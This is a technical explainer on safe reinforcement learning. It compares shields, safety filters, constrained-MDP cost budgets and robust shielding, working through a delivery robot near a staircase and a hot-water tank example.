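# Shielding, reward shaping and simulation pretraining in safe reinforcement learning

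## Why is exploration risky, and what can "safe" mean?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as the program that steers a robot learns by trial and error, without being shown the right action. It tries an action, receives a number called a reward, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that lead to more reward. Engineers used this method to build AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, and now apply it to cars, factories and medical treatment. Outside a game, some of the agent's attempts break things or injure people.

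Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to limit that harm. A shield is a component that checks actions as the agent acts and removes or replaces the unsafe ones. Reward shaping adds terms to the reward so that the agent receives less reward for dangerous behaviour. Simulation pretraining lets the agent make its early mistakes in software, before it acts on the real system. All three techniques address a difficulty inherent in learning by trial and error.

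### The learning loop

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment (for a delivery robot, its position, its speed and nearby objects) and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. It can assign each state a single action or a probability for each possible action.

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function r(s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the present state and action alone, not on how the agent got there. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the rewards collected along it add up to the return:

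r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Learning is a search for the policy with the highest expected return.

The agent usually starts without knowing P or r, so it has to divide its time between exploitation (taking the best action it knows) and exploration (trying other actions to learn their effects). A common rule, ε-greedy, picks a random action with a small probability ε and the best-known action otherwise. Another, R-max, assumes untried actions are good until experience shows otherwise. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), an early agenda for research on accidents in machine learning, points out that such rules have no mechanism for avoiding danger. It adds that more sophisticated exploration may be worse, because an agent that follows a coherent bad plan for many steps can do more damage than one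 that acts at random. Bad exploration only lowers the score in an Atari game, but it can crash a robot helicopter.

### A robot and a staircase

Suppose a delivery robot can cross a building by two routes. The short route runs beside a staircase and gives a reward of 10 unless the robot falls, which happens with probability 0.02 and ends the episode with reward 0. The long route gives a reward of 8 and never leads to a fall. A fall is a violation, meaning an event in which the agent breaks the stated safety requirement.

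The short route earns an average reward of 0.98 × 10 = 9.8, and the long one earns 8. If the robot trains for 1,000 episodes and takes the short route in half of them, the expected number of falls is 500 × 0.02 = 10, and the chance of no falls is about 1 in 24,000. Exploration causes some of these falls, but the robot will keep falling after training because the staircase route has the higher average reward. A robot that has learned its task perfectly takes that route every time and falls about 20 times per 1,000 episodes.

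### Three meanings of "safe"

Researchers use the word "safe" loosely. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found four senses of it in the literature: performing consistently, keeping within constraints, pursuing the objective the designers intended, and accepting human intervention. Most of the technical work concerns constraints, but these also vary, and Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven common formulations. Three kinds of constraint matter most for comparing shields, rewards and simulators.

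**No violation** means that the agent stays within the limit at every step with probability 1. Engineers want this for a robot arm if a single excessive torque can ruin its motors. Under this requirement, the delivery robot is allowed to use only the long route, and it gives up 1.8 points of expected reward per episode. The requirement forbids a route with a one-in-a-billion chance of a fall just as strictly as it forbids the staircase. Wind, worn parts and other people's vehicles may leave the agent with no permitted action.

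**A bounded probability of violation.** Here the chance that the agent enters an unsafe state at any point in some stated period must not exceed a small number δ:

P(unsafe state at some step) ≤ δ

With δ = 0.01 per episode, the robot may toss a coin and take the short route on heads. Its risk is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, and its expected reward rises to 8.9.

The length of the period matters as much as δ. Over 1,000 coin-tossing episodes, the chance of at least one fall is above 99.99%. If the same 1% has to cover all 1,000 episodes together, a single deliberate trip past the stairs breaks the rule. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020) noted in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* that an agent guaranteed only a high probability of safety at each step is still certain to take a dangerous action if the run goes on long enough. Their definition therefore requires that, with probability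 at least 1 − δ, the agent takes no dangerous action at any step of the run.

**An expected cost under a budget.** This is the constrained MDP, the most common formulation in the field. It adds to the MDP a second signal, a cost c(s, a), and a budget d. The task becomes:

maximize E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

where E is the average over everything that chance might do. A problem can have several costs, each with its own budget. The formulation owes much of its popularity to convenience, since the cost total has the same form as the return and algorithms built for one extend to the other. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, class it as a relaxed notion of safety, one that trades a strict guarantee for an average.

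A limit on average cost still permits disasters. Suppose each fall has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.01 per episode, ignoring the discount. Always taking the short route has an expected cost of 0.02, which exceeds the budget, and the long route earns only 8, so the best permitted policy is again the coin toss. With this policy, the robot meets its budget exactly and falls about 10 times in 1,000 episodes. In general, the best policy in a constrained MDP may have to randomize, which is awkward for a machine that people must trust.

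Discounting loosens the limit further. If the staircase lies 100 steps into the trip and γ is 0.99, a fall there counts as only 0.37. A robot that takes the short route every time then has an expected cost of about 0.007, which is within budget despite 20 falls per 1,000 episodes. Measuring costs in money can also hide a disaster. If a fall is priced at 500 and the budget is 10 per episode, with no discount, the robot can still take the short route every time. Its expected cost is the same as that of a robot that scrapes 10 worth of paint off the wall on each trip, so the constraint does not distinguish between them.

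A cost budget can be at least as strict as a limit on the probability of a violation. Suppose each violation has a cost of 1, with no discounting. Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of any violation is then at most the expected number of violations, because every episode that contains one adds at least 1 to the count. A budget of 0.01 on that count therefore guarantees a violation probability of no more than 0.01. The budget can even be too strict. A policy that commits five violations in 1% of its episodes and none in the rest meets the probability limit but exceeds the budget, because its expected count is 0.05. The strength of a cost budget therefore depends a good deal on what the cost counts and whether later costs are discounted.

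García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, already doubted the value of constraints on expected quantities. They noted that someone has to choose the threshold, and that a bad choice makes the constraint too permissive or too restrictive. They also objected that such constraints do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term.

### During training and afterwards

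Any of these promises can apply to the finished policy, to the training that produced it, or to both. García and Fernández left the choice open when they defined the field as learning with attention to safety "during the learning and/or deployment processes". A method that ends with the robot taking the long route has produced a safe policy, even if the robot fell ten times during training. Those falls may be acceptable on padded mats in a laboratory, but not in a hospital corridor.

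Most theoretical results cover only the finished policy, according to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025). Keeping every intermediate policy safe is much harder and usually takes extra assumptions, such as a safe policy to start from. According to *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022), reward shaping yields an agent that minimizes the risk of violations after training, whereas a shield works during training and for as long afterwards as it stays in place.

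They also write that constrained MDPs offer no safety guarantee during learning, which is a little too sweeping. Constrained policy optimization, an algorithm from 2017, limits each update so that the new policy should stay close to its cost budget. The bound on the overshoot, which Kushwaha and colleagues reproduce, is loose because it contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when γ is 0.99. The bound also covers only average cost and assumes that the policy before the update already met the budget, so a robot that starts with no acceptable policy cannot use it.

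### Why safe exploration needs outside knowledge

Any algorithm that guarantees safe exploration needs a safe starting point. If the robot is at a fork with no map and no labels, then whatever rule it uses for its first move, it takes one of the branches with probability at least one half, and that branch could lead to the stairs. Roderick and colleagues therefore hold that without prior knowledge, safety cannot be guaranteed even for the first step. García and Fernández similarly noted that an agent that explores at random must visit a bad state before it can label that state as bad.

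The robot can learn the risk from experience, but only slowly and by falling. With a 2% risk, its first fall comes after 50 short trips on average, and until then the short route looks better, 10 against 8. To show with 95% confidence that a route's risk is below 1%, the robot would need about 300 trips in a row without a fall. If the true risk is 2%, it will almost certainly fall before completing them.

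A little information from outside changes the situation. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers; it takes very little prior knowledge to see which is safer. Algorithms for safe exploration state their version of that knowledge as an assumption:

- Turchetta and colleagues (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, start the agent in a set of states already known to be safe. They assume that safety varies smoothly from place to place, so that the agent can judge nearby states before it enters them.
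- Roderick and colleagues also begin with a safe set, and supply a measure of how alike two situations are. A tightrope walker can then practise on a rope a few feet off the ground and carry the lesson over to the high one.
- *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) assumes a baseline policy whose expected cost lies below the budget by a known margin.

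None of these assumptions comes from the agent's own trials, and if one of them is false, the guarantee no longer holds. Methods that assume less also offer weaker guarantees. In the comparison by Schoellig and colleagues, reinforcement learning without a model of the system needs almost no prior knowledge but has no intrinsic safety guarantee.

Surveys have sorted the field in different ways. García and Fernández separated methods that change what the agent optimizes from methods that change how it explores. Ten years later, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) listed shaping the reward, adding a cost constraint, and blocking unsafe actions. Kushwaha and colleagues group the methods into constrained optimization, shields, risk-sensitive objectives (which weigh the worst outcomes more heavily than the average) and extensions to several agents. None of these schemes has a separate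 heading for simulation, though robots are commonly trained in software first. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez come closest, listing simulators alongside data and human advice as sources of additional knowledge. Treating the techniques as ways to add knowledge is the most useful way to compare them, because they differ in where the designer puts what is known about danger.

For a shield, the knowledge goes into a model of danger and a safety specification, which states precisely what must never happen, or may happen only with a small stated probability. If the model includes the staircase and the specification forbids falls, the shield can block the short route before the first episode, so the robot never has to fall. This works only if somebody foresaw the staircase. Amodei and colleagues thought hard-coded protection was workable for a helicopter, where few things can go wrong and the designers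 know them all, but probably not enough for an agent that runs a power grid.

Reward shaping adds the designer's knowledge of danger to the reward. A penalty for falling specifies how bad a fall is, but not where falls happen. Unless the designer also penalizes going near the staircase, the robot still has to fall down it to learn that it is dangerous.

With pretraining, the simulator supplies the knowledge. The robot still falls ten times in training, but in software, where the falls do no damage. Amodei and colleagues expected that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary, since no simulator captures every complex situation. The robot's simulated training protects it only to the extent that the simulated staircase behaves like the real one.

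## How does a shield decide which actions to block?

A shield has to step in well before a violation. A car heading for a cliff, for example, must brake early because no action can save it in the last metre. So for each action, the shield has to check whether the agent could still avoid every violation afterwards. The designers supply the safety specification and the model of the environment that this check needs.

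*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute such a shield for a learning agent. The method comes from formal verification, the field that proves that circuits and programs meet their specifications. In one example, the agent opens and closes the inflow valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank. It tries to keep the heater's energy use low, without being told how energy use depends on the water level. With the valve open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, whatever the agent does. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each new valve setting must last at least three seconds, to limit wear.

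### The specification and the model

The designers first write the safety specification in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. In it, G means "at every moment from now on" and X means "at the next moment". For the tank, the specification includes:

G(level > 0) and G(level < 100)

G((open and X close) → (XX close and XXX close))

The second line requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more seconds, and a matching line covers opening. These are all safety properties, meaning that any run that violates one does so within finitely many steps. "The robot eventually delivers its parcel" is not a safety property, because no finite wait proves it false. In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) built shields that also enforce properties of this kind, but most shields enforce only safety properties.

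A standard algorithm turns the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that moves between them in response to actions and observations. The automaton enters an error state as soon as a run breaks the specification. The tank's automaton tracks the valve setting and how long the valve has been in that setting.

A second automaton models the environment. It can be crude, as long as it allows everything that can happen in reality. For the tank, it needs only the limits on the flow: the level rises by 0 to 2 litres a second with the valve open and falls by 0 to 1 with it closed. The model has no probabilities and leaves out the heater. In a driving experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall.

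### Working backwards from the violation

The next step combines the two automata into a game between the agent and the environment. In each round, the environment picks any observation that the model allows, and the agent picks an action. The agent loses if the specification automaton ever reaches its error state. Treating the environment as an opponent covers every possible outcome. The tank's game has 602 states, one of which represents every case where the environment does something the model rules out. The agent wins automatically in that state, so the shield's guarantee depends on the model being right.

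*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes how an algorithm then solves the game backwards, starting with the set of unsafe states. It adds every state where each of the agent's available actions could lead into the set, depending on how the environment responds, and repeats this until there are no more to add. The collected states are dangerous, and the rest form the safe set. The computation grows only in proportion to the size of the game.

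For the tank, a level of 100 litres is unsafe. If the valve must stay open for one more second, 98 litres is already dangerous, because 2 more litres could flow in while none flows out. The algorithm finds the other limits in the same way:

| Seconds the setting must still last | Valve open: dangerous from | Valve closed: dangerous up to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 litres | 1 litre |
| 2 | 96 litres | 2 litres |
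| 3 | 94 litres | 3 litres |

Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, so the shield blocks it above 93 litres. Closing the valve commits the agent to three seconds without inflow, so the shield blocks it below 4 litres. Both thresholds follow from the flow limits and the three-second rule, and neither is written in the specification.

The shield's rule can now be written in one line. If W is the safe set, g the present state of the game and l the latest observation, then

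permitted actions = {a : next(g, l, a) ∈ W}

where next(g, l, a) is the game state that follows.

For the delivery robot, this method blocks the staircase route, because the environment can always "choose" a fall there.

### What the construction guarantees

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that these shields are correct, meaning that no run breaks the specification if the environment behaves as the model allows and the agent starts in the safe set. From any state in the safe set, whatever the next observation, at least one action leads to another state in the set. The list of permitted actions is therefore never empty, and the agent never leaves the set.

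The other property is minimal interference, meaning that the shield blocks only what it must. If the shield blocks an action, the environment has some sequence of replies that forces a violation, whatever the agent does later. Alshiekh and colleagues construct an MDP that fits everything observed so far and gives every reply the model allows a positive probability. In this MDP, the blocked action leads to a violation with positive probability. The designers cannot rule out this MDP, so the shield has to block the action.

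The shield is therefore as permissive as the model allows, but it may still be stricter than the real system requires. Better knowledge of the environment lets the shield block fewer actions. If the designers knew only that the inflow was at most 5 litres a second, the shield would have to block opening the valve above 84 litres instead of 93.

Neither proof depends on how the agent learns. A shield can be quick to compute when the model is small. The tank's shield took less than a second, and one for a robot in a 9-by-9 grid with walls and bombs took two seconds.

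### Before or after the agent's choice

Designers can place the same shield on either side of the agent. A pre-shield gives the agent the list of permitted actions before it chooses. A post-shield lets it choose freely and then checks the result:

executed action = a if next(g, l, a) ∈ W, and otherwise a fixed a′ with next(g, l, a′) ∈ W

At the fork, a pre-shield allows the delivery robot to choose only the long route. A post-shield lets the robot choose the short route, then replaces that choice with the long one. The robot moves the same way in both cases, but it can learn different things.

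A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, and several common algorithms have versions that do. A post-shield works with any algorithm, and even with a policy that no longer learns. The post-shield's replacement action can be poor, so Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent submit a ranking of actions. The shield then executes the highest-ranked safe action, and chooses one itself only if every ranked action is unsafe.

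### Allowing a small risk

A shield that blocks every possible violation can leave an agent with no permitted action. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues therefore put the probabilities back into the model and blocked only actions that were too risky.

Let p(s, h) be the lowest probability of a violation within h steps from state s that any policy can achieve. It is 1 if s is unsafe. For any other state, p(s, 0) = 0 and

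p(s, h) = minₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p(s′, h − 1)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The risk of a single action is the same sum without the minimum:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p(s′, h − 1)

This is the same backward computation, but with probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. In the simplest version, the shield allows an action if its risk is at most a threshold δ.

At the fork, the delivery robot's short route has a risk of 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02, and the long route has a risk of 0. With δ = 0.01, the shield blocks the short route, so the robot takes the long one and earns 8. The coin toss, which met the same 1% limit with an expected reward of 8.9, is no longer available because this shield checks the risk of each action separately, regardless of how often the robot would choose it.

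In some states, no action meets the threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) then lets the agent choose among the least risky actions. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also admits actions whose risk is within a set margin of the lowest. Jansen and colleagues avoided the problem with a relative threshold. Their shield multiplies an action's risk by a factor between 0 and 1 and allows the action if the result is no higher than the lowest risk available. A factor of 0.5 thus permits actions up to twice as risky as the safest. The safest action always passes, however dangerous it is. But when one action has zero risk, as the long route does, any factor above zero blocks every action that carries some risk, including the staircase.

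### Why the shield looks only a few steps ahead

Jansen and colleagues gave several reasons for a finite horizon h. Over unlimited time, the probability of a violation is often 1 whatever the agent does, so the shield could not rank actions by risk. Errors in the model also build up as the calculation reaches further ahead, and a short horizon leaves far fewer states to examine. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure takes.

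A shield does not count dangers beyond its horizon. Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on Pac-Man, an arcade game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze, and found that with three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the player from being surrounded. The delivery robot would have a similar problem if the staircase lay 30 steps along a corridor too narrow to turn round in. A ten-step shield would compute zero risk at the fork and let the robot enter. Once the stairs were within ten steps, every remaining action would carry the 2% risk.

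### Small risks add up

A threshold on each action does not limit the risk of a whole trip. Suppose the robot passes the staircase in ten steps, each with a 0.002 chance of a fall, and can turn back safely after any of them. The total risk is still about 0.02. But the calculated risk of each step is only 0.002, because the calculation assumes that the robot will then act as safely as possible, which here means turning back. The shield with δ = 0.01 therefore allows all ten steps. It blocked the same route when the route was a single action in the model, so the result depends on how the designers divide the trip into steps.

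*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* accepts this drawback because the alternatives tend to be too cautious or too hard to compute. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) looked for shields that do limit the total probability of a violation, and proved that none can be both safe and fully permissive. In a simplified version of their counterexample, the agent is sent to one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has a safe door and a door that always leads to a violation. The total probability of a violation must not exceed 0.5.

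A policy that takes the bad door in only one of the two rooms meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both is certain to cause a violation. A fully permissive shield would have to allow each bad door to the policy that takes only that one. But an agent's action in one room doesn't show what it would have done in the other, so the shield cannot tell the acceptable policies from the one that takes both bad doors. The classical shield avoids this problem because its limit is zero, so it blocks every bad door.

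Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. Their optimistic shield adds up the extra risk the agent has taken at each step compared with the safest choice, weighted by the probability of reaching that step. Once a choice would push the total over the limit, the shield permits only the safest actions. Beside the staircase, it would allow five steps, for a total just under 0.01, and then make the robot turn back and go the long way round, after it had already run half the risk. In the two-room example, the optimistic shield allows both bad doors because it assumes that the agent would have behaved safely in the room it did not enter. A pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as riskily as possible in that room, and blocks both doors. This keeps the total under the limit, but in experiments the pessimistic shield permitted the same actions as the classical shield.

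Some shields fall between these extremes and allow the bad door in one room only. They are safe, but permitting anything more would make them unsafe. Heck and colleagues start with the strictest shield and move towards one of these by adding permitted choices from a log of past behaviour, checking each time that the worst case stays within the limit. The shield may change only between episodes, because updating it during an episode can let unsafe policies through. The method may need a very large log. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead adds a risk allowance to the state and limits the agent's action probabilities accordingly. Any policy that depends only on this enlarged state is then provably safe.

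### Computing the shield on the way

An offline shield, computed before training, needs a risk for every state and action. The full Pac-Man game has about 10⁵⁰ states, largely because each dot may or may not have been eaten. The dots affect the score but not the danger, and leaving them out reduces the model to about 10¹² states. Jansen and colleagues also analysed each ghost separately and ignored any too far away to reach the player within the horizon. The computation for their largest maze still took about six hours on a single processor core, with a horizon of ten steps.

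Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) avoided most of that work in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* by computing risks only for states the agent is about to reach. They noted that many agents make real decisions only occasionally. A robot in a corridor has nothing to decide until the next crossing, so the shield can use the travel time to calculate the risks. It works out which situations the robot could face at the crossing, given everything that other moving agents might do, and then computes the risk of each route the robot could take from there. If another agent chooses a direction in the meantime, the shield can update the result.

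They tested this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each player steers a growing snake and must not hit the other. They timed 200 computations for each setting. Every computation that looked up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second. At 20 steps, the average was under a second, but the slowest took about three seconds. The time grows exponentially with the number of steps, and near 30 steps the average exceeded ten seconds.

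Könighofer and colleagues compare these times with the six hours for Pac-Man. The comparison is loose because the games differ and the six hours covered a whole maze, while each online computation covers a single decision. An agent that plays for long enough may need many of these computations. The clearer advantage of online shielding is that it works in places that are too large to analyse in advance or whose layout is unknown until the agent arrives.

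Its main weakness is that the answer isn't guaranteed to be ready in time. Könighofer and colleagues recommend it only where the agent can safely wait. For example, it suits a delivery robot at a crossing but not a car on a motorway.

### Shields in ordinary training scripts

For years, few reinforcement learning researchers used shields, partly because the software came from another field. Tempest, which appeared in 2021, computes shields for probabilistic models, but its users had to work from the command line and connect the resulting table of risks to their own training code. In 2026 Pranger and Könighofer released TempestPy, an extension that makes this connection within Python, the language most training code is written in.

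A training script needs three extra commands to write out the model, compute the risk of every action in every state, and place the shield around the environment. Changing the threshold, for example from 0.05 to 0.01, requires editing only one number. The extension can also treat other agents as opponents, as in the tank's game, while still using probabilities for everything else.

The first command works only for a set of grid worlds that Pranger and Könighofer supply, with slippery floors and moving adversaries. For any other environment, users must write the model themselves, and a function that translates the agent's observations into the model's states. Tempest also lists every state individually, which restricts it to small models. Its threshold applies to single actions, so small risks can still add up over a run.

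### Safety filters for continuous motion

A real robot's position and speed vary continuously, so no table can list all its states. For such systems, control engineers developed their own shields, which they call safety filters. These usually change the agent's command as little as possible, for instance by slowing the robot instead of rerouting it.

**Control barrier functions.** The designer chooses a function b(x) that is positive or zero in the states x where the robot should stay, and negative elsewhere. Suppose the state changes according to dx/dt = f(x) + B(x)u, where u is the command to the motors. The filter then requires

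∇b(x) · (f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −α(b(x))

The left side is the rate at which b changes. The function α is zero at zero and increases from there, so b may fall quickly while it is large, but must stop falling when it reaches zero. At each moment, the filter solves a small optimization problem, called a quadratic program, to find the command closest to the agent's that satisfies this condition. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* that if a barrier function with such a condition exists, the robot can be kept in the chosen set.

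Suppose the delivery robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from the stairs and that its command sets its speed directly. Let b be its distance from the stairs in metres, minus 0.5, and let α(b) = b per second. The robot may then approach at up to 2 metres per second when it is 2.5 metres away and 0.5 metres per second when it is 1 metre away, and it must stop at 0.5 metres. A larger α would let it brake later and harder.

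This gradual intervention is an advantage over filters that use a precomputed safe set, which typically act only at the set's boundary. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches by turning a safe set into a barrier function, with a single parameter that sets how strongly the filter intervenes.

Finding a suitable barrier function can be difficult. If the motors control acceleration instead of speed, the command doesn't immediately change how fast the distance shrinks, so the filter can't satisfy the simple condition by adjusting the command. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) points to higher-order barrier functions for such cases. The motors may also be too weak to satisfy the condition, in which case the quadratic program has no solution. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety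 Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests for linear systems that certify in advance that a solution exists throughout a region.

**Model predictive shielding.** Instead of looking for a barrier function, the designer can supply a backup policy, such as braking, and a set of states in which that policy keeps the robot safe indefinitely, such as standing still on level ground. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, calls a state recoverable if the backup policy can bring the robot from there into this set within N steps without a violation. Before each action, the shield simulates what would happen:

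1. It computes the state x′ that the agent's action would lead to.
2. It simulates the backup policy from x′ for up to N steps.
3. If x′ is recoverable, the agent's action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup policy acts.

Suppose the robot moves towards the stairs at 1.5 metres per second and can slow down by 1 metre per second each second. It needs 1.5² / 2 = 1.125 metres to stop. If it is 1.3 metres from the edge and chooses an action every tenth of a second, one more step at full speed leaves 1.15 metres, which is enough. A second step would leave only 1 metre, so the shield brakes instead. Control returns to the agent as soon as its action passes the test again, which may happen before the robot stops.

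Bastani proves that a robot that starts in the safe resting set never violates the safety constraint, because each step either leads to a state that the shield has just found recoverable or follows a backup plan that the shield has already checked. The proof assumes that the simulation matches the robot's motion exactly, with no randomness. The time needed for each check grows in proportion to N, whereas the time needed to check every state in advance can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. If a check runs out of time, the shield can treat the state as unrecoverable.

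The backup policy is not designed to complete the task, and a robot that brakes at every obstacle may make little progress. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) added a planner that searches for a better alternative, such as steering round the obstacle. It accepts a plan only if the original backup policy could recover from every state in it. On 13 benchmarks, the new shield intervened 76% less often after training than the original method, and the agent's returns were 29% higher.

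**Reachability values.** A state from which braking fails may still be safe if the robot can swerve. Reachability analysis takes every possible manoeuvre into account. Let m(x) be the margin of safety in state x, for example the distance to the stairs, counted as negative past the edge. If w stands for disturbances such as a slippery floor and F(x, u, w) for the next state, the value of a state is

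V(x) = min{ m(x), maxᵤ min_w V(F(x, u, w)) }

V(x) is the smallest margin the robot will ever have, starting from state x, if it steers as well as possible and the disturbances are as bad as possible. The safe set consists of the states where V(x) ≥ 0. The filter allows any command that keeps V at or above zero whatever the disturbance, and replaces any other command with the one that makes V as large as possible. This is a continuous version of the tank's game, with the disturbance as the opponent.

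If the robot can only brake, V is its distance from the edge minus its stopping distance. At full speed, V is 0.025 metres when the robot is 1.15 metres from the edge and −0.125 metres when it is 1 metre away, so this filter brakes at the same moment as Bastani's. If the robot had room to swerve, V would be higher and the filter could wait longer.

Computing V for every state is difficult. With 100 grid points per variable, a system described by its position and speed along a line needs 10,000 values, but a robot with six state variables needs 10¹². Bastani notes that many methods for verifying safety in advance can handle only a few dimensions.

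### Correcting an action with one formula

All three filters need equations for how the robot moves. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, wanted a filter that engineers could build from recorded data alone. They considered quantities such as a temperature or a distance, each with a limit C, and assumed that the next value depends roughly linearly on the action:

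c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)ᵀa

Here c(s) is the present value, a is the action written as a list of numbers, and g(s) gives the sensitivity of c to each of those numbers. A neural network learns g from recorded steps. The safety layer then finds the action closest to the agent's choice μ that keeps c(s′) at or below C. If at most one limit matters at a time, the answer is

λ = max{ 0, (g(s)ᵀμ + c(s) − C) / (g(s)ᵀg(s)) }

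a* = μ − λg(s)

The numerator of λ is the amount by which the agent's action would exceed the limit. If the action would stay within the limit, λ is zero and the action goes ahead unchanged. With several limits, the layer computes a λ for each and applies the correction for the largest.

Suppose the delivery robot is 0.8 metres from the stairs and must stay at least 0.5 metres away. To express this as an upper limit, let c be minus the distance, so that c = −0.8 and C = −0.5. The proposed action is to move at 1 metre per second towards the stairs and 1 metre per second along them, for half a second. Only motion towards the stairs affects c, so g = (0.5, 0). Then λ = (0.5 − 0.8 + 0.5) / 0.25 = 0.8, and the corrected action is (0.6, 1). The robot still moves along the stairs at 1 metre per second but approaches them at only 0.6 metres per second, so it ends the half-second exactly 0.5 metres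 away.

The formula takes three lines of code and almost no computing time, but it guarantees less than the other filters. It checks only the next step and does not compute a safe set, so a permitted action can lead to a state where no correction is strong enough. Dalal and colleagues allowed for momentum by leaving a margin within the limits, and they restricted the method to systems in which a dangerous trend can be reversed within one or a few steps. The sensitivities are also only estimates. In their experiments, the network learned them from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, and an episode ended early if the agent broke a limit. On a real machine, the network would have to learn from records of normal operation instead of random actions.

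## What happens to a shield's guarantee when its model is wrong?

A shield guarantees its specification only while the environment behaves as the model allows. In the hot-water tank, the shield lets the agent open the valve at 93 litres because, under its model, at most 6 litres can flow in over the next three seconds. If a worn valve lets in 3 litres a second instead of 2, the level can reach 102 litres and the tank can overflow, even though the shield has worked as designed.

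A shield's guarantee can survive some errors in its model. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) proved that a shield that only has to keep the agent out of bad states remains valid as long as its model includes every transition that can happen. The model may also include transitions that never happen, and it doesn't need probabilities. If the tank's designers had included an inflow of 5 litres a second in the model, the guarantee would have held despite the worn valve.

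A designer who is unsure of the model can therefore protect the guarantee by making the model more pessimistic, but the agent will earn less reward. A shield built from such a model blocks the delivery robot's short route however small the risk of a fall is. To permit small risks, the designer has to know their probabilities.

### Wrong probabilities

Suppose the true risk of a fall on the short route is 0.02, but the model sets it at 0.005. With a threshold of 0.01, the shield permits the route. The robot takes it every time and falls about 20 times in 1,000 episodes, instead of the 5 the model predicts. An engineer could easily make this mistake by watching 200 trips, seeing one fall and estimating the risk at 1/200 = 0.005. With a true risk of 0.02, the chance of seeing at most one fall in 200 trips is about 9%.

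Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace each estimated probability with an interval. For one fall in 200 trips, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard choice for proportions, runs from about 0.0001 to 0.0275. The shield treats the environment as an opponent that may pick any probabilities inside the intervals. For each state it computes a bound β on the risk of a violation, assuming that the agent acts as safely as it can:

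β(s) = minₐ max_P Σ P(s′ | s, a) · β(s′)

Here P ranges over all probabilities that fit the intervals, and β is 1 in unsafe states.

The agent starts with a violation budget, the total risk that the specification permits. At each step it divides the remaining budget among the states that may come next. The shield accepts a choice only if the average of the new budgets, weighted by the worst-case probabilities, is no higher than the current budget. No state may receive less than its β.

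The budget applies to the agent's action probabilities, so the shield does not have to ban the short route. With a budget of 0.01, it lets the robot take that route with probability up to 0.01/0.0275, or about 0.36. The true risk is then about 0.007 and the expected reward 8.65. As the engineer records more trips, the interval shrinks and the robot's policy approaches the coin toss, which earned 8.9. A similar shield that relied on the single estimate of 0.005 would let the robot take the short route every time, at twice the permitted risk.

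Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the true probabilities lie inside the intervals, every policy the shield permits meets the limit on the real system, both during and after training. In their experiments, this condition held with 95% confidence. The remaining 5% is the chance that the data were misleading, in which case the shield may be wrong on every trip until someone recomputes it.

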